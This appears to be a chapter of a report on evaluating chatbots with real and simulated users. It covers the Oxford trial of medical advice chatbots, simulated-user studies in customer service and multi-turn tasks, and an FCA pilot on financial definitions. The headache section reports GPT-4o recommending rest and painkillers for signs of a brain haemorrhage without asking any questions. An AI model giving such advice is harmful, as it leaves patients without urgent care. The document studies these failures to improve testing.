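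A safety claim about triage should therefore give results for at least two wordings and both forms of answer, report emergencies separately from the overall score, and name the version tested. The January results may not apply to Health in ChatGPT, a space for sharing medical records that OpenAI has since announced (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*).

None of these tests let a model ask a question and receive an answer, which OpenAI says is the most important part of the product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance. The DKA vignette could include a glucose reading that the model receives only if it asks, and the tester would score the recommendation that follows. Every model would then be tested on the same patient, and a model that asked a good question would get credit for it.

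## The Oxford trial of medical advice to the public

The triage tests in the previous section gave chatbots complete cases written by researchers, but a patient has to describe her own symptoms and then decide what to do about the reply. A team led from the University of Oxford, including Andrew Bean and Rebecca Payne, measured how well people do both. They collected their data between August and October 2024 and published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

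When the models worked alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. People who used their ordinary sources chose the right course of action about as often as those using the models, and named relevant conditions more often.

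### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about illnesses that start at home, from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, A&E or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and any condition on any list counted as relevant. The vignettes also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

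The 1,298 participants were UK adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The team randomly assigned them to four arms. In three arms, participants used a chatbot without knowing which model it ran. One arm had OpenAI's GPT-4o, another had Meta's Llama 3, and the third had Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. Participants in the control arm could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Most participants in the trial worked through two vignettes, and the team collected 600 responses from each arm.

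Every participant said which service the patient needed and which medical conditions had influenced that choice. The choice of service was right if it matched the doctors' choice. The conditions answer was right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, with some misspellings accepted and no penalty for wrong guesses.

To test the models alone, the team gave each one the full text of each vignette and the same two questions, 60 times. They added this test after preregistering the trial, so the preregistration covers the comparison between arms but not the better-known gap between models and users.

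### What each arm achieved

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition, mentioned in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition, participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right course of action, participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

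The paper's abstract describes participants with a model as "no better than the control group" on both outcomes. This understates the result for naming relevant conditions, where all three model arms did significantly worse. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If participants with a model named one about a third of the time, the control group did so about 47% of the time. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged.

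None of the model arms differed significantly from the control arm in how often participants chose the right course of action. Across all four arms, participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and in every arm they tended to choose less urgent care than the patient needed. With 600 responses per arm, the margin of error on a difference between two arms is five to six percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

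The models alone weren't very good at this second task, choosing the right service. Llama 3 almost always named a relevant condition but chose the right service less than half the time. Its users did not do significantly worse than the model alone, so even perfect communication would have helped them little on this task. GPT-4o's users had more to gain, since the model alone scored at least 20 percentage points higher than they did.

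### Where the information was lost

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, roughly 26 percentage points below the original 95% for the vignettes. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. This second drop was larger, though newspaper reports concentrated on what users failed to tell the chatbot.

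To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One user told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct diagnosis was gallstones.

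The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave a participant in the UK an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some users recovered from errors like these. In a case of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms at first, and the user guided it to the right answer.

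The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That is probably too harsh on the users. In the paper, 16 of 30 opening messages were incomplete, but nearly half of those users later added more. An incomplete message also isn't obviously the user's mistake. As the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) points out, doctors spend part of their training learning which questions to ask people who don't know what is relevant.

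The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Participants could have produced a loss of this size by choosing at random among the chatbot's suggestions. Suppose that every conversation that mentions a relevant condition also mentions one irrelevant condition, and that the participant writes down one of the two at random. The 69% would then fall to about 34%, close to what the trial found. Participants may have trusted the chatbot but been unable to tell which of its suggestions fitted the patient.

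Other explanations probably play a part. One of the trial's GP co-authors writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the right diagnosis when they answered. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which people used chatbots and symptom checkers to gather and analyse information but put it together and made the final decision themselves, so a correct suggestion could still be lost. *But it sounded confident*, a survey of how people judge medical advice from chatbots, found that participants rejected inaccurate advice in some scenarios and often agreed with it in others.

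Some of the fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% comes from how the team marked the answers. A model working alone could list any number of conditions and needed only one match, while participants rarely listed more than one or two. The 69% figure may be slightly too high, because GPT-4o extracted the names of conditions from the conversations, and a condition that the chatbot mentioned only to rule it out would presumably have counted.

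### Two conversations about one headache

In one vignette, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage and needs emergency care. Two participants given this vignette talked to GPT-4o and got opposite advice.

The first participant reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or a tension headache. It recommended a dark room, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller, and advised seeing a doctor if the symptoms continued or got worse. Its reply contained no questions. Someone who followed this advice would have chosen self-care, the least urgent of the five options.

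The second participant mentioned the same three symptoms but said the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that this could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and that the user needed emergency help immediately.

"Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. The paper presents the pair as an extreme case of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages. But the first message leaves out the sudden onset, one of the main signs of this kind of bleed, so the two messages differ in meaning as well as wording. The savings example has the same problem, because the customer in it never mentions her monthly payments.

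The missing fact doesn't fully justify GPT-4o's answer to the first participant, who had mentioned a stiff neck, another warning sign. A cautious doctor would at least have asked how the headache began. To separate the effect of the missing fact from the effect of the wording, a tester could add "it came on suddenly" to the first message and run both versions many times, then reword each version without changing its facts. Random token sampling could also have contributed, since each participant had only one conversation.

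Even a participant who sensibly followed the good reply could have been marked wrong. The reply suggested going to the emergency room or calling the emergency services, but A&E and an ambulance were separate options on the trial's scale, and the doctors had chosen only one of them.

### What the control arm makes it possible to conclude

The control arm had the same vignettes and pay but no chatbot, and its participants chose the right course of action about as often as those who used one. Without this comparison, the low scores would be hard to interpret. The scores might have been low because the vignettes were too difficult for anyone without medical training, or because Prolific's participants weren't trying. A company could also have pointed out that its users chose the right service more than twice as often as someone guessing.

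A study of the models alone would have supported a very different recommendation. Its authors would have seen the models name a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Had they also tested members of the public with search engines, they would have found a score of about 47%, and they could reasonably have concluded that a chatbot would double the public's ability to recognise an illness. Exam questions would have been just as encouraging. The team took 236 questions about the same illnesses from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and the models usually reached the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about an illness, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got the matching vignette right. (The team also tried simulated users, which the next section covers.)

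Because participants were assigned at random, there is good evidence that the chatbots caused the difference in how well the groups named medical conditions. The team replaced 98 participants because of technical faults. Another 101 dropped out after starting the main task, but they were spread fairly evenly across the four arms. Strictly speaking, the trial measures the effect of telling people to use a chatbot, since some participants also used other sources.

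The marking gave anyone who listed more conditions a better chance of a match. If people who searched the web tended to write longer lists, some of the control arm's lead would come from list length rather than a better understanding of the case. The results for course of action don't have this problem, because everyone chose exactly one.

Payne, the trial's lead doctor, warned in a statement from Bangor University that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. The headache conversation supports this, but the trial didn't find that people with a chatbot chose the wrong service more often than people without one. It provides stronger evidence that these chatbots didn't help than that they made people less safe.

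Participants' opinions of language models were a poor guide to how well they had answered. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control arm to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although their answers were no better than the control arm's on one outcome and worse on the other.

### Acted symptoms and small payments

Participants received £2.25 each and had no symptoms. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating AI in medicine at Stanford University, told the newspaper that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. This limits every trial that uses vignettes, though it is hard to say in which direction it biases the results.

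The trial could underestimate how much a chatbot can help people who are ill, because participants worked from vignettes instead of their own symptoms. If a chatbot asks whether the pain gets worse after a meal, a real patient can answer, but the vignette may not include that detail. A real patient also has a reason to read the whole reply and to ask again if it doesn't make sense.

On the other hand, the vignette gives the participant a written list of facts, including some that a patient might never think to mention. The doctors chose common conditions with symptoms that people can describe without medical terms. Participants weren't in pain, frightened, or trying to convince themselves that nothing was wrong. A patient with a real subarachnoid haemorrhage is unlikely to write a careful description of the symptoms.

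Participants in the control arm acted out the same symptoms for the same pay, so acting can explain the lack of a benefit only if it hinders people with a chatbot more than people with a search engine. It might, because a conversation depends more on what the patient can say than a web page does. But general carelessness would have lowered the scores in all four arms, so it can't easily explain why the chatbot arms did worse at naming conditions.

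Ten vignettes are also a small sample of illnesses, and adding participants would not have made it larger. Results might differ for rare diseases, or for common ones with unusual symptoms. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic conditions only after models succeed with vignettes. This is sensible, because a wrong answer could lead someone with a brain haemorrhage to stay at home.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

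All three models were old when the paper came out. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had phased out the version in the trial, and that its current models answered health questions much better and were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The GP co-author replies in the Gavi article that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Neither statement settles whether they do. Users could still leave out half of a better model's correct suggestions when they write down their answers, and a triage test without users, like those in the previous section, can't show whether the gap between models and users has changed.

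Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford comparison with models from late 2025 or 2026, though later evidence covers parts of the problem.

Newer models do ask questions, but they often give advice first. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from July 2026, when the researchers sent GPT-5.5 a short message from someone who was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The reply recommended sips of water and bland food, listed the warning signs, and only then asked four questions, including one about major medical conditions. That question is the important one for a diabetic who has skipped her insulin, because vomiting can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, but she may feel too ill to read that far.

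The team then tested three recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases that started with vague messages. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When a system prompt told the models to ask questions first, none of the first replies did this. The prompt was less successful at getting the models to ask the right questions. In the vomiting case, only one model asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply with the instruction, and none did without it. The first replies also depended on how alarming the opening message sounded. When the patient wrote that their chest hurt, all three models asked questions straight away, with or without the instruction.

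These were single runs with scripted patients, so they show what the models did but not whether anyone would have benefited. The Oxford figures allow a rough estimate of how much asking first could help. Suppose good questions raised the share of conversations that mentioned a relevant condition from 69% to the 95% that the models reached alone. If users still included only half of those conditions in their answers, they would score about 47%, roughly the same as the control arm, which used search engines and the NHS website. To do better, a chatbot would also have to make clear which of its suggestions mattered most.

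*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes Wayfinding AI, a chatbot designed around asking questions, which it shows in a separate column from its answer. US participants tried it and an ordinary chatbot on their own health questions. Wayfinding AI asked specific clarifying questions in 96% of conversations, and participants were more satisfied with it and found its questions more relevant. Their satisfaction doesn't show that they reached better decisions, as the results for GPT-4o users in the Oxford trial demonstrated. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a different design, in which the chatbot follows the American Medical Association's flowcharts. It took the correct path 99.1% of the time, but the conversations were simulated.

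Two studies avoided the problem of acted symptoms by recruiting people who had real ones. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a study in which Fitbit app users discussed their own symptoms with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned users to different system prompts. If users hadn't yet seen a doctor, the researchers asked them two weeks later whether they had a diagnosis. This design is good for finding out which style of questioning works best, but it can't show whether people would have done as well without a chatbot, because every arm had one. Users also reported the diagnoses themselves.

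In the other, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations. The study had no comparison group. It also took place in a clinic, where a doctor could catch the chatbot's mistakes, while the student with the headache had nobody to catch them.

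The closest thing to a repeat of the Oxford trial is a Chinese trial with 6,360 participants, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It gave participants vignettes and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. According to Veeva's listing, the chatbot used DeepSeek's models, and the researchers also planned to compare participants' answers with their first guesses, the model's own answers and doctors' decisions. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

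Anyone who repeats the Oxford design now will have to decide what the control arm may use. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll from the same year in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. AI summaries at the top of search results were also still uncommon when the Oxford team collected its data. If participants can use whatever they normally use at home, many will use a language model. A new trial could bar the control arm from using one, which would measure what chatbots add to older sources, or allow it, which would measure whether a particular product works better than what people already do.

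## Simulated users in place of people

A company that updates its chatbot every month can't recruit a thousand people to test each version, so many testers use simulated users, language models instructed to play the part of a person. For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations for about $5,000, or about 2.5 cents each. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid each human participant $5 to answer 13 questions, or about 40 cents a question before bonuses. Simulated users are also quick, and a tester can send the same simulated customer to two versions of a chatbot, whereas a person repeating a task already knows something about the answer.

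When researchers have run the same tasks with people, the simulated users have usually made the chatbot look better than it was, and their conversations have often gone wrong for different reasons than people's conversations did.

### How to build a simulated user

The instructions for a simulated user usually contain a persona, a goal, some facts and a rule for ending the conversation. For the savings question they might be:

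- **Persona:** You are 34, work shifts and write short messages on your phone.
- **Goal:** Choose one of the bank's four savings accounts.
- **Facts:** You have emergency savings, can put away £200 a month, won't need the money for a year and don't want to invest it.
- **Ending:** Stop when you have chosen an account, or after ten messages.

A program passes messages between this model and the chatbot until the conversation ends, then checks which account the simulated saver chose.

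These instructions don't cover when to reveal the facts, so a language model may put all of them in its first message, which turns the conversation back into an ordinary test question. The tester could add a rule such as "mention the £200 a month only if the chatbot asks", but then the test can't measure how often customers leave it out, because the tester has already decided that.

A simulated user may also show more knowledge than the person it represents would have. The model can explain what a regular saver account is, even if the 34-year-old shift worker would not know. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people did.

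### ChatBench

Chang and colleagues had people answer 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU with the help of a chatbot. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some participants tried each question on their own first, and others went straight to the chatbot. All participants had to send at least one message but could write whatever they liked. The dataset contains 7,336 of these conversations, plus 50 answers that each model gave to each question without a user.

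When the models worked alone and answered in free text, GPT-4o scored 25 percentage points higher than Llama on average. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points when they had tried the question first. A bank that saw only the benchmark scores might pay for the stronger model and get much less benefit than it expected.

Only 34% of the conversations went as a benchmark assumes, with the user copying the question more or less exactly, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. Some users got questions wrong that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. In those conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer only 36% of the time. Users had often asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a number. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, the larger loss came after the chatbot had mentioned the right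 condition. The tasks probably explain the difference, since copying the answer to a maths problem is easier than choosing between several illnesses.

The team then trained GPT-4o to play the user. Each training example showed it a real conversation up to some point, and it learned to produce what the person did next. They trained it on conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and users' accuracy on individual questions, where 1 would be perfect.

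| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering with a letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, answering in free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than giving the model the question directly. It rarely made the mistakes that people make, so it predicted perfect scores on far too many questions. Training made it much more accurate, but for Llama it was still only slightly better than the free-text method, which needs no simulated user. Its predictions after training were off by an average of 15 points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama. Some of that error comes from the human results, because some questions had as few as five human answers.

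The test questions also came from the same subjects as the training questions, and both sets of participants came from the same website, so a bank couldn't assume that this simulated user would behave like its customers. To train its own, the bank would have to collect conversations with real customers, though it could reuse those conversations for later versions of the chatbot.

### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

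The Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* also repeated its experiment with simulated patients. The researchers gave a language model each vignette and the two questions that participants had answered, and told it to consult one of the three chatbots. They ran ten conversations for each of the 30 combinations of vignette and chatbot.

The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. People who used the same chatbots scored at least 13 and 26 percentage points lower, respectively.

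The simulated patients also poorly predicted which vignettes people would find difficult, which makes their overestimate harder to correct than a constant one. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. People did somewhat better on the vignettes that the simulated patients got right. The regression slopes imply a difference of roughly 20 to 33 points, depending on the chatbot, with margins of error of 25 points or more. For naming conditions, the simulated patients' results had no relationship to people's.

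This was one fairly simple design, and ten vignettes are too few to measure the relationship precisely. But the failure to predict who would name the right condition is serious, because people with chatbots did worse than the control group on that task.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Several studies from 2026 compare simulated users with people on customer service tasks. Two of them use τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as an agent for an online shop or an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or bookings in a database, and a program checks whether the changes are correct.

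*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customers, with a success rate that reached 77.8%.

The simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also more polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages contained polite language and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% for people. These differences could well explain the higher success rates, but the study did not vary them one at a time. In a small test with 50 tasks, telling a simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some habits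 more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The success rates themselves may be inaccurate. In 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, the human customer thought the agent had succeeded. Some customers may have missed a mistake in the database, but the benchmark also has known faults. The same program marked the conversations with people and with simulators, so this problem affects the 63.6% success rate more than the gap between the two groups.

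Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the error depends on who the customer is. They used GPT-4o as the agent and recruited people in four countries for 18 of the shopping tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six success rates measured with simulated customers, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The calibration error in the table is the average absolute gap between the simulated and human success rates at those six levels. All participants in the table were aged 18 to 34.

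| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |

Among US participants of all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% was almost exactly right for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. The gap was widest, at 19 points, among people aged 55 and over, but that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

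Errors can also cancel out in an accurate average. With people in the US, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Chance could explain part of the first result, because the team sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and an agent that fails five times may succeed on the sixth. Chance explains the second result less convincingly, though each success level had only three tasks.

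Conversations with simulated and human customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. They attributed 62.2% of the human failures to the customer alone, who had often misunderstood the instructions or followed only part of them. A developer who studied only the simulated conversations would spend too much time on the agent's errors and too little on helping confused customers.

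A simulated user can seem real without predicting how well a model will do with real users. In *SWE-Together* (2026), people compared real and simulated users of a coding agent and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated messages looked real, but the agent could still succeed more often with one kind of user than the other. A simulator can also match the success rate of real users without reproducing the ways they fail. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes simulators adjusted to match real users, who had a success rate of 61%. When Llama played the user, an unadjusted simulator came closest to that rate, even though the adjusted ones were generally better at reproducing the kinds of failure.

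A simulator that produces lower scores isn't necessarily more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which a simulator trained on real users' messages substantially lowered assistants' scores. Zhou and colleagues also got lower scores from four specialised simulators, but attributed this to the simulators' trouble following instructions. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

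### Questions revealed over several turns

Laban and Hayashi used simulated users for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a model does worse when it receives the same facts gradually, so the simulated user had to control the timing and did not need to behave much like a person. They split 600 tasks, including maths problems and requests for code, into small pieces and gave them to 15 models in three ways. The savings question would look like this:

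| Condition | What the model receives | Average score, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One message containing the whole question | 100% |
| List | One message listing the pieces as bullet points | 95.1% |
| Conversation | "Which account should I pick?", then "I can save £200 a month", and so on | About 61% |

The list condition is a prompt sensitivity test because it rewords the question and keeps all the facts. It lowered the models' scores by about 5%. The conversation contains the same facts in similar words, so most of its 39% loss must come from spreading the facts over several turns.

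Prompts also vary within a conversation, because everything said so far, including the model's own replies, is part of the prompt for the next reply. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early and then relied on it. A chatbot might recommend the fixed-term account after the saver's first message and stick with it after the saver mentions the £200 a month. Restating every fact in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 93.0% it got from the original questions. Its earlier replies presumably still misled it.

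The models also became much less consistent. Laban and Hayashi ran each task ten times and compared a model's 90th percentile score with its 10th. The gap more than doubled, to about 50 points, while the 90th percentile fell by only 16%, so two customers could reveal the same facts at the same pace and get very different advice.

Laban and Hayashi do not claim that these conversations are typical. Real users often give more than one fact at a time, although a smaller experiment with two models found a similar problem when the question came in just two parts. But the simulated user supplied every fact by the end unless the model answered correctly sooner. Many people never supply them all, including nine of the 30 Oxford participants whose conversations the researchers read.

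Models can learn to handle this better. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models can solve the task but misread what the user wants. A training experiment supports this view. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait or ask when facts were missing, and to answer as they would have if given everything at once. On maths problems, the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores.

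Newer commercial models have improved less than one might expect. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team tested later models on the same six kinds of task and found a loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python code.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found smaller losses with ten models that searched a collection of documents before answering factual questions. Scores fell by 11.7% on average. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points and Gemma-4-31B only 0.7, though Gemma's answers became much less consistent between runs. The tasks were different, so the smaller average loss does not show that models have improved since 2025.

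The loss also had a different cause. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording the question as a list lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading the list over several turns recovered about 0.6. The new wording often made the search miss useful documents, and later searches in the conversation found some of them. A tester who compared only the original question with the conversation would have blamed the conversation for a loss caused by the wording.

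### What simulated users can and can't replace

Simulated users are good at finding failures. If a bank's chatbot recommends the wrong account to a simulated saver who has given it all the facts, the bank has a real fault to fix. The simulated saver doesn't have to be typical, as long as a customer could plausibly have sent the same messages. Better simulators can find more faults. In *VISTA* (2026), simulated users that could both work through a product's screens and call its software directly found up to 42% more distinct failures than those that could do only one.

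Simulated users are much less useful for estimating how often customers will run into a failure than for finding it. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends the right account 95% of the time when savers mention their monthly payments and 40% of the time when they don't. If 90% of simulated savers mention them, the chatbot will score 89.5%. If only half of real customers do, it will be right only 67.5% of the time, so the simulation greatly underestimates the failure's effect. The bank could correct this error by counting how often real customers leave the payments out, but other differences between simulated and real customers would remain.

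Using several simulators helps show whether a result depends on how one model behaves. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with simulators that had not been used to train them and found weaknesses similar to those in a study with people. But simulators may agree because they share the same error, as *Wrong Together* (2026) points out.

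Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for a broad comparison of systems, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. This seems a sensible way to choose between two versions of a chatbot. But the bank still needs a trial with people and a control arm to find out whether customers are better off with the chatbot than without it.

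## Varying the prompt in financial tasks

The FCA's 2025 research note covers the savings experiment and one other pilot, which tested whether language models could define financial terms in simple English. The FCA asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, for a definition and an example of each of 241 terms, and varied how much instruction the models got. The terms and reference definitions came from the Plain English Campaign and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

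Every request had the same system prompt. It told the model to act as a financial literacy teacher, to give no financial advice, and to write as if talking to an 8-year-old in the UK. The message that followed had three versions:

- The naïve prompt asked the model to "explain" the terms.
- The zero-shot prompt asked it to "simplify, summarise and provide a definition" for each.
- The few-shot prompt added 20 worked examples to the zero-shot instruction.

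FCA staff rated the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, absence of misinformation, absence of jargon and quality of the example. Two people rated each combination of model and prompt. The FCA also used two automated measures. One was the Dale-Chall readability formula, which gives higher scores to text with long sentences and difficult words. The other measured how close a definition was in meaning to the reference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same).

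| | Readability (lower is simpler) | Similarity | Accuracy rated 4 or 5 | Absence of jargon rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference definitions | 7.52 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5, naïve | 7.00 | 0.66 | 93.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 6.84 | 0.65 | 96.3% | 92.1% |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot | 6.58 | 0.67 | 92.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, naïve | 5.20 | 0.65 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 4.97 | 0.64 | 82.2% | 86.5% |
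| GPT-4, few-shot | 4.99 | 0.66 | 92.5% | 88.6% |

A score of 7.52 suits readers aged 14 to 16, and GPT-4's scores of about 5 suit readers of about 9 or 10.

### Which differences hold up

GPT-4 wrote more simply than GPT-3.5, with a readability gap of 1.75 points and a standard error of about 0.1, too large to be explained by chance. The FCA describes this result inconsistently. In the annexes, it first reports a substantial improvement in readability from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but then describes GPT-4 as slightly worse, apparently because someone mistook a lower score for a worse one. In the research note, the FCA reports little evidence of differences between the models on either kind of measure.

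With the zero-shot prompt, GPT-3.5's ratings for absence of jargon rose from 72.9% to 92.1%, and GPT-4's accuracy ratings fell from 94.4% to 82.2%. Each combination had only two raters, so one strict rater, rather than the prompt, could have caused either difference. If one rater gave a 4 or 5 for accuracy to 94% of GPT-4's zero-shot definitions and the other to only 70%, the average would be 82%.

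In a regression that adjusted for differences between raters, the FCA found no statistically significant effect of model or prompt on any of the four ratings. The zero-shot prompt lowered accuracy by an estimated 3.1 points, with a standard error of 3.5. In a second analysis, the FCA averaged the two raters' scores and so could no longer adjust for how strict each rater was. The zero-shot prompt then seemed to lower accuracy by 4.2 points, and the few-shot prompt to lower the total score, which runs from 4 to 20, by 0.32 points. Both effects were statistically significant, but they could easily come from differences in which raters marked which definitions. These regressions estimated a single effect of each prompt across both models, so they don't rule out a problem that only GPT-4 had.

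One significant effect on the automated measures is also doubtful. According to the regression, the zero-shot prompt raised similarity by 0.008, but the table shows lower average similarity with that prompt for both models. Either the regression result or the table is probably wrong.

The note also overstates the ratings when it reports that over 90% of responses from both models got a 4 or 5 "on all the criteria". Averaged over the three prompts, GPT-3.5 reached only 83% for absence of jargon, and GPT-4 was just short of 90% for both absence of jargon and accuracy. The claim is true only of the average across all four criteria, which is about 92% for each model.

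### Why this is only partly a sensitivity test

The naïve and zero-shot prompts ask for roughly the same thing, so comparing them comes close to a test of wording. The few-shot prompt adds 20 model answers, so it changes more than the wording. Even with the naïve prompt, the system prompt had already asked for a simple definition and supplied a template, which may be why the three versions performed so similarly.

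A proper sensitivity test would use several paraphrases of the zero-shot instruction and keep everything else fixed. Each rater would get a random mixture of definitions from all the versions, without knowing which version produced each one, so that a strict rater would lower every version's score equally.

### What the automated measures missed

Neither automated measure predicted the total human score. The only clear link was between similarity and accuracy. A definition that was 0.1 closer to the reference was 1.7 percentage points more likely to get an average accuracy rating of at least 4, and the raters had the reference definitions as a guide. The relationship may be weak partly because the definitions were good, so nearly every rating was a 4 or 5 and there was little variation to predict.

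The disagreements between the two kinds of score are more useful to a bank than the correlations. The FCA picked out 49 disagreements, and in 21 of them staff gave at least 19 points out of 20 to a definition that was harder to read than the reference. People who work in finance may not notice that a sentence is difficult for everyone else.

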